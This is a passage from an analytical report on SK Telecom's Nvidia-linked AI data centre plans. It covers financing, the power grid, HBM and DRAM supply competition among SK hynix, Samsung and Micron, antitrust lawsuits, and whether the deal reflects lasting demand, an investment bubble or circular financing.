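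SK Telecom is putting 330 billion won into SK Hyper in 2026 and up to 420 billion more by 2030, a total of up to 750 billion won, or about four months of operating profit. If no customers came, it could lose some of this money, though it could probably resell land that has a power connection. The bigger risks start after a customer signs, when SK Telecom has promised to deliver a working site by a set date and has borrowed to build it.

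The approach also means that the letter of intent with Nvidia does not determine how fast SK Telecom builds. Park said in November that SK Telecom aimed to secure customers for the first capacity by mid-2027 at the latest, and would then complete permits and construction. If the customers sign later, the opening planned for the second half of 2029 will probably slip too, regardless of how many GPUs Nvidia can supply.

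SK Telecom has not announced a binding contract with any customer for the gigawatt-scale sites. Park did not name the three or four global operators that SK Telecom was negotiating with. Two obvious candidates are Anthropic, which signed a memorandum on SK Telecom's data centers in July, and Amazon Web Services, which is already at Ulsan. SK's own companies could use some of the computing capacity, but they are unlikely to need 2 gigawatts of it.

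### Who has offered money so far?

Outside investors have agreed to invest in SK Telecom's existing data centers, but not yet in the gigawatt-scale ones. In August, the American investment firm KKR and a group led by the Korean firm IMM Investment agreed to pay about 3.08 trillion won for 49% of SK Horizon. KKR will own 29% and the IMM group 20%. SK Telecom will receive about 1.9 trillion won for shares it already owns, and SK Horizon will issue new shares for the other 1.2 trillion. SK Telecom (2026) gave faster decisions and more focused investment as reasons for setting up SK Horizon.

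The price implies that SK Horizon as a whole is worth about 6.3 trillion won. That is encouraging for SK Telecom because it shows that large investors will pay for Korean data centers. But investors in SK Hyper would face much more uncertainty because, unlike SK Horizon, it has no working sites or paying customers.

Nvidia's role in the financing is still undecided. SK wrote in July that it would pursue investment cooperation with Nvidia, but Nvidia has not announced any sum since. Besides buying shares, Nvidia could help by guaranteeing a lease, as it did in Ohio. A guarantee in Korea would make it easier for SK Telecom to borrow. If it came with a promise to use Nvidia's systems, it would also address Nvidia's problem with tenants that prefer other chips. However, the guarantee would leave Nvidia with losses if a tenant failed.

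SK Telecom may also sell its stake in Anthropic, which it bought for $100 million in 2023 and which is now worth far more. Park said the decision would depend on market conditions, the need for investment money, and how closely the two companies might work together. The last consideration is sensitive because Anthropic is a possible tenant.

Park sounded less confident about dividends in November than in August, when he said SK Telecom would limit its own investment to what its finances and a stable dividend allowed. In November he said that the company's own spending would inevitably rise even with outside money, and that it had only begun to review its payouts for 2027 and later. SK Telecom has other demands on its cash, including contributions to an AI investment company led by SK hynix. Shareholders should know more by the time it sets its dividend for the first quarter of 2027.

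### How Naver's plan compares

Naver's AI factory is much smaller than SK Telecom's but more definite.

| | Naver | SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Existing data center in Sejong | Ulsan and other candidates, with none assigned to the Nvidia plan |
| 2027 | 55 MW in the first half, 100 MW by the end of the year | First AI factory, size not published |
| Next step | 200 MW by 2028 | Gigawatt-scale sites from the second half of 2029 |
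| Later goal | Gigawatt scale | Up to 2 GW with Nvidia |
| GPUs | About 100,000 at 200 MW | 800,000 to 1 million at 2 GW |
| Investment partners | Nvidia and Brookfield | KKR and the IMM group for existing sites only |

Naver's dates come from Korea JoongAng Daily's report on the June plan. In July, Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield confirmed the 200 megawatts. Newsway, a Korean business news site, described Naver's deal with Nvidia and Brookfield and SK Telecom's deal with KKR and IMM as part of a trend of companies sharing the cost of AI data centers with outside investors. Unlike SK Telecom's partners, Naver's are backing the Nvidia project itself.

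If both companies keep to their schedules, Naver will have about 100,000 GPUs running before SK Telecom opens its first gigawatt-scale site. SK Telecom plans to build ten times Naver's planned 200 megawatts, so it would overtake Naver after completing just over a tenth of its plan, unless Naver has expanded further by then.

### How much electricity would it use?

Running at full power all year, the 2 gigawatts of AI factories would use 17.5 terawatt-hours (2 gigawatts times 8,760 hours). That would add 3.2% to the roughly 550 terawatt-hours South Korean customers used in 2024. The factories would add about 2% to peak demand, which reached 97.1 gigawatts in August 2024. The share of the peak is smaller because a data center uses nearly as much power at night as by day, while air conditioning drives the national peak on hot afternoons. GPUs are not always busy, so actual annual consumption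 would be somewhat lower, at 14 terawatt-hours if the average load were 80%.

These amounts are manageable for the country but very large for a single customer. At the end of 2022, South Korea's 147 data centers had contracts for a total of about 1.8 gigawatts. The electricity bill of 3.2 trillion won would be about 40% higher than SK Telecom's current operating profit, so any long contract with a tenant has to settle who pays if power prices rise.

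SK's full program would be much harder to supply. Data centers drawing a constant 15 gigawatts would use 131 terawatt-hours a year, almost a quarter of what South Korea consumed in 2024. In its long-term electricity plan of February 2025, the government forecast peak demand of 129 gigawatts in 2038. SK Telecom wants its data centers to reach 15 gigawatts in 2035, which would be more than a tenth of that peak. The plan adds two large nuclear reactors with a combined capacity of 2.8 gigawatts, but they are not due until 2037 and 2038.

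### Getting the power to the site

Many of South Korea's large nuclear and coal plants are on the coasts, while about half the population lives in and around Seoul, and the transmission lines between them are congested. The government has therefore made it harder to connect large new customers where the grid is short of capacity. Since 2023, the state utility KEPCO has been able to refuse a customer of 5 megawatts or more if the connection would endanger the supply to others. Since June 2024, most new users of 10 megawatts or more, a hundredth of what a 1-gigawatt site would draw, have also had to pass an assessment of their effect on the grid.

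SK Telecom's choice of regions suits these rules. Ulsan is an industrial city with nuclear reactors nearby. Another affiliate, SK Gas, runs a gas-fired power station of about 1.2 gigawatts there, and SK Gas's president joined Chey at the Ulsan event in September. The station could in principle supply most of a 1-gigawatt site, but its existing customers would then have to buy power elsewhere. The site would also need the grid as a backup, because power stations shut down for maintenance and faults. Korean law allows power producers in designated zones to sell directly to local customers, and Ulsan applied for this status with data centers in mind. Gas power might put off tenants that have promised to use clean energy.

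The southwest has the opposite problem from Seoul. It produces more solar power on sunny days than its lines can carry away, and in 2024 KEPCO postponed most new connections for power plants there until the end of 2031. A large data center could use some of the surplus locally, but every night it would need other sources or a great many batteries.

SK Hyper needs its own high-voltage substations wherever it builds. In November 2026, SK Telecom signed an agreement with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean power equipment maker, to secure the main components for 345-kilovolt substations, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. A 345-kilovolt line needs less than half the current to carry the same power as a 154-kilovolt line, the next level down in the Korean grid. Lining up a supplier early makes sense because large transformers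 often take two years or more to arrive, and SK Telecom could easily miss its 2029 date if it ordered them only after customers had signed in mid-2027.

KEPCO may also have to strengthen the lines that lead to the substations, and these projects often run late because of local opposition. In August 2024, the city of Hanam, near Seoul, refused to let KEPCO enlarge a substation that was to receive power from the east coast. KEPCO won its appeal that December, but the dispute delayed the project by months. A law that took effect in September 2025 speeds up permits for the most important lines and increases compensation for people who live near them.

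Residents have also fought data centers themselves, mostly around Seoul, over noise, heat and fears about electromagnetic fields. Ulsan's data center stands among factories in a national industrial complex, which should make such protests less likely. In 2025, members of parliament proposed special laws for AI data centers that would simplify permits and relax some electricity rules. Faster permits would especially help SK Telecom, because it has only about two years between the deadline for its first customers and the planned opening.

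SK Telecom is also looking to build outside South Korea. *SK텔레콤, 해외 5GW AIDC 추가 확보 나선다…아시아 AI 인프라 허브로* (박, 2026) reports that the head of SK Hyper recently presented colleagues with a plan for another 5 gigawatts abroad, which would bring the total to 20 gigawatts by 2035. These sites would not depend on the Korean grid, but they would compete with Ulsan for tenants, investors and Nvidia systems.

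## What does the deal mean for rival chipmakers and other memory buyers?

Samsung was gaining on SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before July, and the deal does not seem to have stopped it. AMD and Broadcom, which design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, have turned to Samsung for memory. Makers of PCs, phones and ordinary servers are paying much more for memory, mostly because of a shortage that began in late 2025. The deal could make things worse for them later if it ties up capacity that SK hynix could otherwise switch to ordinary DRAM.

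### Who supplies the HBM?

Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM revenue in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Samsung then overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, and a forecast by the bank UBS that Samsung would lead narrowly in 2027. The most recent published split between suppliers for the HBM4 in Vera Rubin alone is from June. *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*, in The Next Web, attributed that split to unnamed industry analysts.

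| Estimate | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, Q2 2025 (Counterpoint) | 64% | 15% | About 21% |
| HBM revenue, Q1 2026 (Counterpoint) | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| HBM revenue, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint) | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| HBM revenue, Q3 2026 (Bernstein) | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | Not given |
| HBM shipments in bits, 2027 forecast (UBS) | 39% | 41% | About 20% |
| HBM4 for Vera Rubin, June 2026 (unnamed analysts) | 60–70% | 25–30% | The rest |

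Bernstein's result depends heavily on its method, so it is safer to say that Samsung has nearly caught up with SK hynix than that it leads. Bernstein used South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages HBM, and estimated third-quarter growth at 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix. Its figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix, which would mean the two were already almost level. But Counterpoint put Samsung's revenue at only two-thirds of SK hynix's in that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares leaves Samsung still about a fifth behind in the third quarter.

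The split for Vera Rubin is even less certain. In March, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Tapped as NVIDIA Rubin HBM4 Suppliers* (2026) cited a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung that Samsung would supply most of Vera Rubin's HBM4, while SK hynix would keep more than half of Nvidia's HBM orders overall. Three months later, the analysts quoted by The Next Web attributed most of the HBM4 to SK hynix as well. They may have been describing planned allocations rather than deliveries. Samsung probably supplied most of the HBM4 Nvidia received in the first months, because it began commercial shipments in February and SK hynix began volume shipments only at the end of June.

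Samsung's HBM4 uses a newer generation of DRAM than its competitors' first versions do, and Samsung makes the base die with its own 4-nanometer process. Samsung advertises a speed of 11.7 gigabits per second per connection. According to Hankyung, it had effectively passed Nvidia's tests at 10 and 11 gigabits per second by March, while SK hynix was still working on the 11-gigabit test. In September, Nvidia published a lower bandwidth figure for Rubin that requires only about 9.4 gigabits per second per connection. This makes Samsung's speed lead less valuable and probably helps SK hynix.

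Sources disagree about whether Micron will supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin. Huang said in June that all three makers had clearance to do so, but SemiAnalysis considered Micron effectively out, and Hankyung expected Micron's HBM4 to go into cheaper Nvidia processors.

### Why Nvidia keeps several suppliers

In February, TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to use all three makers because none of them could meet Rubin's needs alone. Using all three also reduces the risk of delays. TrendForce reported in June that problems with the data signals in SK hynix's HBM4 had delayed customer approval, and that SK hynix had moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM in the meantime. If SK hynix had been the only supplier, Nvidia would have had to delay Vera Rubin.

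Having several suppliers should also help Nvidia bargain over prices, though less than usual during a shortage. Hankyung reported in March that SOCAMM2, a server memory module, cost about $1.30 per gigabit, close to the price of HBM3E. Because HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit, a wafer of ordinary DRAM could earn roughly three times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM at those prices. Samsung could therefore credibly tell Nvidia that it would rather make ordinary DRAM. A long-term agreement gives a memory maker a reason to keep making HBM even when ordinary DRAM pays better.

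Nvidia has kept working with Samsung since the summit. In August it reportedly asked both Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). In June, Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, said he had discussed HBM4E, HBM5 and contract chipmaking with Huang.

While memory is scarce, the SK deal takes few sales from Samsung and Micron, because they can sell everything they make. It would hurt them more in a downturn. Suppose Nvidia buys 100 stacks, 60 from SK hynix under a firm commitment and 40 from Samsung and Micron without one. If Nvidia's needs fall to 80 stacks, SK hynix still sells 60 and its rivals' sales halve to 20. Samsung and Micron are signing contracts of their own, which can protect them. 박 reported in June that some in the industry thought Samsung's long-term agreements might already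 be worth hundreds of trillions of won.

### What Samsung and Broadcom agreed

Samsung announced its own large partnership at the San Francisco summit. Broadcom, its partner, designs networking and wireless chips and helps companies such as Google develop custom AI processors. Samsung (2026) described a memorandum of understanding that the two companies expect to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. It has three parts:

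- **Memory.** Samsung would supply HBM and other memory for Broadcom's next generation of AI processors.
- **Chip manufacturing.** Samsung would make Broadcom chips, including wireless communications chips, with its 2-nanometer and later processes.
- **Packaging.** Samsung would join chips together with 2.5D packaging, which usually places them side by side on a layer of silicon wiring, and 2.3D packaging, which typically uses a cheaper organic layer.

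Samsung did not say how the $200 billion is divided among these parts. Wireless chips were the only product it named for its factories. It promised memory for Broadcom's AI processors but did not say it would manufacture the processors themselves. Broadcom could therefore carry out much of this plan while TSMC continues to make its main AI chips.

*Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) calls the agreement a contract. Both "order" and "contract" are too strong, because the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which is usually no firmer than Nvidia and SK's letters of intent. By contrast, Samsung's $16.5 billion agreement with the carmaker Tesla in 2025 was a manufacturing contract.

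SK and Samsung are using their memory to win different kinds of business. SK hynix makes memory but buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, and another SK company plans to build a data center with Nvidia's systems. Samsung can offer contract chipmaking, memory and packaging together. A customer that buys all three has fewer suppliers to coordinate, but it has to be satisfied with Samsung's manufacturing as well as its memory.

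Samsung has had difficulty winning advanced chip orders away from TSMC, and the memory shortage may now help it. Yang (2026) wrote in *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* that long-term orders from Broadcom could fill more of Samsung's advanced factories. The payments would be simpler than in the SK deal because Broadcom would pay Samsung, whereas Nvidia and SK companies would buy from each other.

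### Makers of competing AI chips

An AI processor is useless without memory, so a company that has secured manufacturing at TSMC can still miss its sales target if it can't get enough HBM. Nvidia could make HBM harder for competitors to get by reserving supply years ahead. Its high profit margins also let it outbid most of them.

AMD seems less exposed to the SK deal than its memory needs suggest, because it was already relying mainly on Samsung. Its MI455X GPU has 432 GB of HBM4, 50% more than Rubin. In March, AMD (2026) announced a memorandum under which Samsung, already its main HBM3E partner, would be the primary supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X. The memorandum also covers server memory, and the two companies planned to discuss having Samsung manufacture AMD chips.

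If SK hynix reserved more HBM for Nvidia, AMD would lose a secondary supplier rather than its main one. The greater danger for AMD is that Nvidia also buys more from Samsung. Higher HBM4 output at Samsung would reduce that risk. *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that market watchers expect Samsung to expand production of the newer DRAM used in its HBM4, and to raise its HBM4 prices in 2027.

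SK hynix's other agreements suggest that it has not promised all its supply to Nvidia. Microsoft, Anthropic and others account for about a third of the value of SK's summit partnerships. Microsoft designs its own AI processors, but its agreement with SK hynix is for server memory, which makes it weaker evidence about HBM. SK hynix has 14 long-term customers, and in October it said it had settled 2027 volumes with its "main HBM customers", which implies that Nvidia is not the only one.

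Nvidia's purchases, estimated at $80 billion a year, would make up about a quarter of SK hynix's revenue at the third-quarter pace, leaving plenty of memory for others. But they would be about three times what SK hynix was earning from HBM in mid-2026. If Nvidia spent most of the money on HBM, its competitors could find it much harder to get HBM from SK hynix than ordinary DRAM, at least until new plants open.

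Smaller chip designers are in the weakest position. They can't commit to five years of purchases or pay large deposits as easily as AMD or Broadcom, and TrendForce warned in July that customers without long-term agreements may face higher prices and longer waits. Some avoid HBM altogether. Cerebras, for example, keeps data in memory built into its very large processors, but this memory holds far less than HBM in the same area of silicon.

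South Korea's government is also pursuing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The day before the summit, its science ministry signed a memorandum with AMD to build and test AI systems that combine AMD processors with Korean-designed ones.

### PCs, phones and ordinary servers

HBM affects laptop prices because both use DRAM from the same companies, often from the same factories. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix earned about $16 billion from HBM in the third quarter, or 13% of their combined DRAM revenue of $128 billion. HBM probably used a much larger share of their wafers. If it sold for the same price per bit as other DRAM but needed three times as many wafers per bit, its share was about 30%. If it sold for more per bit, its share was smaller.

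Cloud companies also want more ordinary server memory. North American cloud providers placed extra orders for server modules even after signing long-term agreements, according to a TrendForce finding reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. These orders pushed up the price of conventional DRAM. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in one quarter, to $192.6 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 (TrendForce) | DRAM revenue | Change from second quarter | Market share |
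|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% | 20.6% |
| Nanya (Taiwan) | $4.2 billion | +59.9% | About 2% |
| Winbond (Taiwan) | $1.5 billion | +48.9% | Under 1% |

Nanya and Winbond grew fastest because they sell older types of DRAM, which the three large makers have been giving up to concentrate on advanced products. Companies that make televisions, routers and industrial equipment often use these older chips and can't switch to newer ones without redesigning their products. They can face a shortage even though AI data centers don't use the chips they buy.

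TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server DRAM would rise 13 to 18% in the third quarter, and that prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth. If server module prices rose by both amounts, a module would cost 24 to 36% more at the end of the year than in the spring. At the March SOCAMM2 price of $1.30 per gigabit, the 16 GB of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost about $166. This is only a rough guide, because PC makers buy other types of module at other prices, but at anything near that price, memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap laptop.

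Buyers with price caps in their long-term agreements face smaller increases than other buyers. TrendForce estimated that these caps applied to about half of all DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter. If prices for that half did not rise at all, an average increase of 10 to 15% would mean 20 to 30% for everyone else. Real caps allow some increases, so the gap should be smaller. SK hynix's results do show a gap. 李 reported in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座* that the company's early agreements had kept some of its prices below the market in the second quarter. This was one reason its share of the DRAM market had fallen to 26%, from 39% a year earlier, on Counterpoint's figures.

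PC and phone makers can resist higher memory prices only by buying less. TrendForce said prices would rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, partly because these companies have difficulty absorbing further increases. They can put less memory in each device, raise their own prices or accept a lower profit. *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026) described manufacturers facing both rising component costs and price wars over their own products, which makes it hard to pass the increase on.

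Memory buyers are unlikely to get relief soon. TrendForce expected the supply of server memory modules, measured in bits, to grow by only 15 to 20% in 2027, possibly more slowly than shipments of the processors that need them. It thought server DRAM prices could keep rising through the second half of that year, though more slowly.

### How much of this is due to the deal?

Very little of the 2026 increase in memory prices can be attributed to the deal. Conventional DRAM prices had been climbing steeply since the fourth quarter of 2025, about nine months before the summit, and were already rising more slowly by 21 July, three days before the announcement (권, 2026, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*). The letters of intent did not move any wafers from one product to another that summer. Even without them, Nvidia would have bought all the HBM4 it could get. SK hynix's 43% revenue growth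 in the third quarter also owed a lot to higher DRAM prices for cloud companies, which are separate customers from Nvidia.

The deal might have alarmed other buyers, who saw Nvidia and Microsoft reserving memory for years, into hurrying to order more. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the rush for long-term agreements that was already under way in June.

From 2027, the deal could affect other memory buyers more directly, and could either help or hurt them. When its HBM4 was late in 2026, SK hynix could use some of the spare capacity for server and low-power DRAM, which helped other buyers a little. If it promises Nvidia fixed volumes for five years, it will be less free to do this when ordinary memory runs short. But guaranteed purchases make new plants easier to finance. As 권 reported, SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity in five years, which works out to about 15% a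 year. PC and phone makers would benefit if Nvidia's commitment led SK hynix to add more capacity than Nvidia ended up using, but would lose if Nvidia's orders filled the new plants and took some of the existing capacity too.

### Competition law

No competition authority appears to have announced an inquiry into the Nvidia and SK partnership. The legal challenges to the memory makers so far are private lawsuits about prices, which buyers filed before the July deal.

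Buyers filed a class action against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California on 25 June. They allege that prices of general-purpose DRAM rose by 700% in four years (권, 2026, *삼성·SK하이닉스·마이크론, 美서 D램 가격담합 집단소송 휘말려*). They also allege that the three companies coordinated their move to HBM and used it as cover for cutting production of DDR3 and DDR4, two older types of memory (James, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*).

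The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, because competitors can legally cut production at the same time if each decides independently. Federal courts have twice refused to infer a conspiracy from parallel cuts by DRAM makers, according to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026). The makers have an obvious innocent explanation, since AI customers wanted HBM and paid well for it. That explanation is weaker for any period when a wafer of ordinary DRAM would have earned more, although long-term commitments to customers could still explain why the makers kept producing HBM. DRAM makers have conspired before. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices in the United States and to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million, respectively.

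A challenge to the Nvidia deal itself would need a different argument, that Nvidia had reserved so much memory that its competitors could not get enough. US courts have usually treated a contract as a serious problem only if it closes off at least 30 to 40% of a market. SK hynix has half of HBM revenue, so Nvidia would have to reserve 60 to 80% of SK hynix's HBM to reach that level. This is conceivable, given how much Nvidia buys, but AMD and Broadcom's arrangements with Samsung would make it harder to prove that competitors could not buy enough elsewhere. An authority would also need to see the final contract, particularly any clause that gave Nvidia first claim on new output or stopped SK hynix from selling similar memory to others.

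## Does the deal reflect lasting demand or an investment bubble?

The memory shortage of 2026 is real, and SK hynix can probably count on strong demand until about 2028. But the deal appears to run until 2031, and the case for strong demand after 2028 rests mostly on forecasts by companies that sell memory and GPUs. The partnership is mainly reciprocal trade. It would become circular financing if Nvidia also funded SK Telecom's purchases, but Nvidia has announced no such funding.

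### The case for lasting demand

SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026. The profit was more than seven times that of a year earlier, and brokerages had expected only 77 trillion won, according to Nam. At an 80% margin, buyers paid about five times what the memory cost SK hynix to make and sell, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get enough of it elsewhere.

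Net profit was 39.8 trillion won, about a third below forecasts, according to 金融界's *利空出尽！全线上涨，全球AI最重要的一份财报出炉了！* (2026). But operating profit is a better guide to demand, because items outside the memory business can distort net profit. In the second quarter, those items had lifted net profit to 93.9 trillion won, more than the company's revenue.

The second-quarter figures also suggest that supply was limiting HBM sales. Ansari and Kyal found that SK hynix shipped 7.4% less HBM than analysts had forecast, but at prices 6.1% above forecast. If demand had weakened, prices should have fallen short too.

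SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. According to 董, the company forecast on its October earnings call that the market for AI data center infrastructure would grow by 40% a year until then, which would make the market almost four times as large as in 2026. It also expected the electrical capacity secured by large cloud companies to more than double in 2027. A company that has reserved power for a data center has a strong reason to fill it with computers.

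The company argues that demand is also broadening. Ordinary businesses and national governments are starting to invest in AI, and robots and self-driving cars could need a lot of memory later. If demand does broaden, a spending cut by one or two cloud companies would do less damage.

New supply will take time to arrive. In MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026), C.J. Muse, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor, said makers now wait one to two years for production equipment. Muse expects this to limit how much capacity they can add.

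Nvidia is still growing too. It expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The forecast assumes no sales of data center processors to China. However, next quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) noted. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after total revenue rose 20% in the quarter to October. Nvidia often exceeds its forecasts, so the slowdown may be smaller.

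AI developers' sales have grown quickly too. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. This growth is probably the best argument against a bubble, because the money comes from people and companies that use AI. Their sales still have to grow a great deal to justify data center purchases from Nvidia, which now run at $430 billion a year.

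### The case for a bubble

SK hynix has gone from heavy losses to record profits in three years. It lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and earned 7 trillion a year later, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit, outshining Samsung in AI chip*. Two years after that, it earned 83.3 trillion. Production grew far less than profit, and most of the difference came from higher prices and a shift to more valuable products.

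Most of SK hynix's revenue growth still comes from rapid price increases, which can reverse quickly. Its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its total revenue rose 32%.

That can happen even if demand keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than makers expected when they ordered their plants. In a hypothetical example, buyers want 10% more memory than makers can supply. Makers then increase supply by 25% a year, but demand grows by only 15%.

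| | Supply | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 110 | Shortage |
| After one year | 125 | 126.5 | Almost balanced |
| After two years | 156 | 145 | Surplus |

Demand has risen by about a third in two years, but makers still have more memory than they can sell. Buyers that stocked up during the shortage would worsen the surplus by using their stocks before ordering more.

SK hynix says it can put up buildings early and delay the equipment if demand weakens. This protects it from some of its own mistakes, but it cannot stop Samsung and Micron from expanding. After SK hynix's second-quarter results, analysts raised their estimates of its 2026 capital spending by 20%, according to Ansari and Kyal. The company plans to spend considerably more in 2027.

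Many of the buyers depend on investors and lenders. In the October quarter, Nvidia earned 44% of its data center revenue from AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, up from about 31% a year earlier. The rest came from the largest cloud companies, which can pay for much of their equipment from existing profits. Some of the newer AI cloud companies have to borrow to buy equipment.

Even the richest companies are raising money. In late October, Meta was planning to raise $95 billion for AI infrastructure, and Anthropic's computing commitments had reached as much as $637 billion, according to a headline on the page of 每日经济新闻's *SK海力士涨幅扩大至10%* (2026). Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing rapidly or investors cover the shortfall.

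Financing has already become harder for SK hynix's group. In October, it stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its American flash storage subsidiary. Its chief executive cited volatile financial markets and the fall in chip shares, according to 권 and 박. SK hynix has plenty of cash and can wait, but a young cloud company that has to pay for GPUs next quarter may not be able to.

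Some of the orders may also not be firm. Elon Musk, whose companies are large buyers of Nvidia's GPUs, wrote in November that many of Huang's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). Nvidia's reported supply commitments of $390 billion suggest that much of the supply is under written contract, but Musk could still be right about deals beyond that sum, which may include the later years of the SK partnership.

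Finally, the forecast of a shortage through 2030 comes from SK hynix, which benefits if customers believe it. The company knows its customers' plans better than outsiders do, but those plans can all change at once. Investors seem doubtful. MarketWatch reported that SK hynix shares traded at just 3.1 times projected 2027 earnings, so about three years of profit at that level would equal the company's entire market value. Investors normally pay much more for profits they expect to last.

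### Is the partnership circular financing?

In circular financing, a seller gives a customer money, or helps it borrow, and the customer spends the money on the seller's products. The flows in the two arrangements look like this:

- Circular financing: Nvidia → investment or loan guarantee → customer → payment for GPUs → Nvidia
- The memory supply: Nvidia → payment for memory → SK hynix
- The data center: SK Telecom → payment for GPU systems → Nvidia

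Suppose Nvidia invests $40 in a startup, which adds $60 from other investors and buys GPUs for $100. The GPUs cost Nvidia $25 to produce. Nvidia reports $100 of revenue and $75 of gross profit, and it owns a stake in the startup. If the stake becomes worthless, Nvidia has made only $35, because $40 of the revenue was its own money. The sale also made demand look stronger than it was, since other investors put up only $60.

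A loan guarantee works similarly, but Nvidia pays nothing at first. A bank lends the startup the $40, and Nvidia has to repay it only if the startup can't.

This kind of financing can make sense. A startup with good customers may be unable to borrow because it has no track record, and Nvidia may understand the startup's business better than a bank does. The danger is that many of these startups fail at once. In the late 1990s, the American equipment maker Lucent lent money to young telephone companies to buy its equipment. When several of them went bankrupt, Lucent lost the money it had lent them as well as future sales.

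Nvidia finances some of its customers. The best-known case is its investment in OpenAI, cut from a planned $100 billion to $30 billion. GamesBeat expected OpenAI to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also backed loans to AI startups that buy its GPUs. According to *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress reportedly raised concerns inside the company in spring 2026 about how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. In November, Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support."

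The SEC, the US securities regulator, is examining Nvidia's accounting. According to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026), the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and press reports have not established which issues the SEC is examining. The reports drew attention to a change in how Nvidia assigns revenue to countries, which has no obvious connection to SK.

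The SK partnership, as announced, does not fit the pattern. Nvidia pays SK hynix for memory that it needs for products it sells around the world, and it would want that memory even if SK Telecom bought no GPUs. SK hynix, which receives the money, and SK Telecom, which buys the GPUs, are also separate companies with different shareholders.

SK hynix could pass some of its earnings to SK Telecom's project, for example by investing in it. Money Nvidia had paid for memory would then return to Nvidia. But Nvidia still wouldn't be financing its own sales, because it would have received the memory and would carry none of the data center's risk.

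The partnership could become partly circular if Nvidia invested in the data center or guaranteed a lease. If Nvidia invested $7 billion, it would fund a tenth of the roughly $70 billion that its systems might cost, and SK Telecom would still have to raise the rest from others. An investment or guarantee of $35 billion would make the order much weaker evidence of independent demand.

Nvidia could also fund purchases of its own GPUs through a data center tenant. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which has signed a memorandum on SK Telecom's data centers. If Anthropic became a tenant, some of that money could reach SK Telecom as rent and return to Nvidia as payment for GPUs. Anthropic has many other investors and paying customers, so Nvidia's investment would probably cover only a small share of the rent.

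SK hynix is more exposed to circular financing through Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia's payments to SK hynix are ordinary purchases, but every GPU that a startup buys with Nvidia's help needs HBM. If Nvidia stopped supporting these buyers, it would need less memory. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be without it. The same uncertainty applies to Nvidia's memory orders.

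### What the share prices show

The June agreements came during a worldwide fall in chip shares. When asked about it in Seoul, Huang said people should be excited that they could buy shares more cheaply, according to Taipei Times' *Nvidia unveils S Korean deals* (2026). Because the whole industry was falling, the change in SK hynix's share price that day is weak evidence of how investors judged the agreements.

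The market reaction to the July announcement is also hard to assess. Nvidia posted it after the US and South Korean stock markets had closed for the weekend, so Seoul had only two trading days before SK hynix published its second-quarter results on Wednesday 29 July. Investors had known for days that Chey and Huang would meet, and Korean memory shares had begun to recover from a steep fall by 22 July, so some of the reaction may have come before the announcement.

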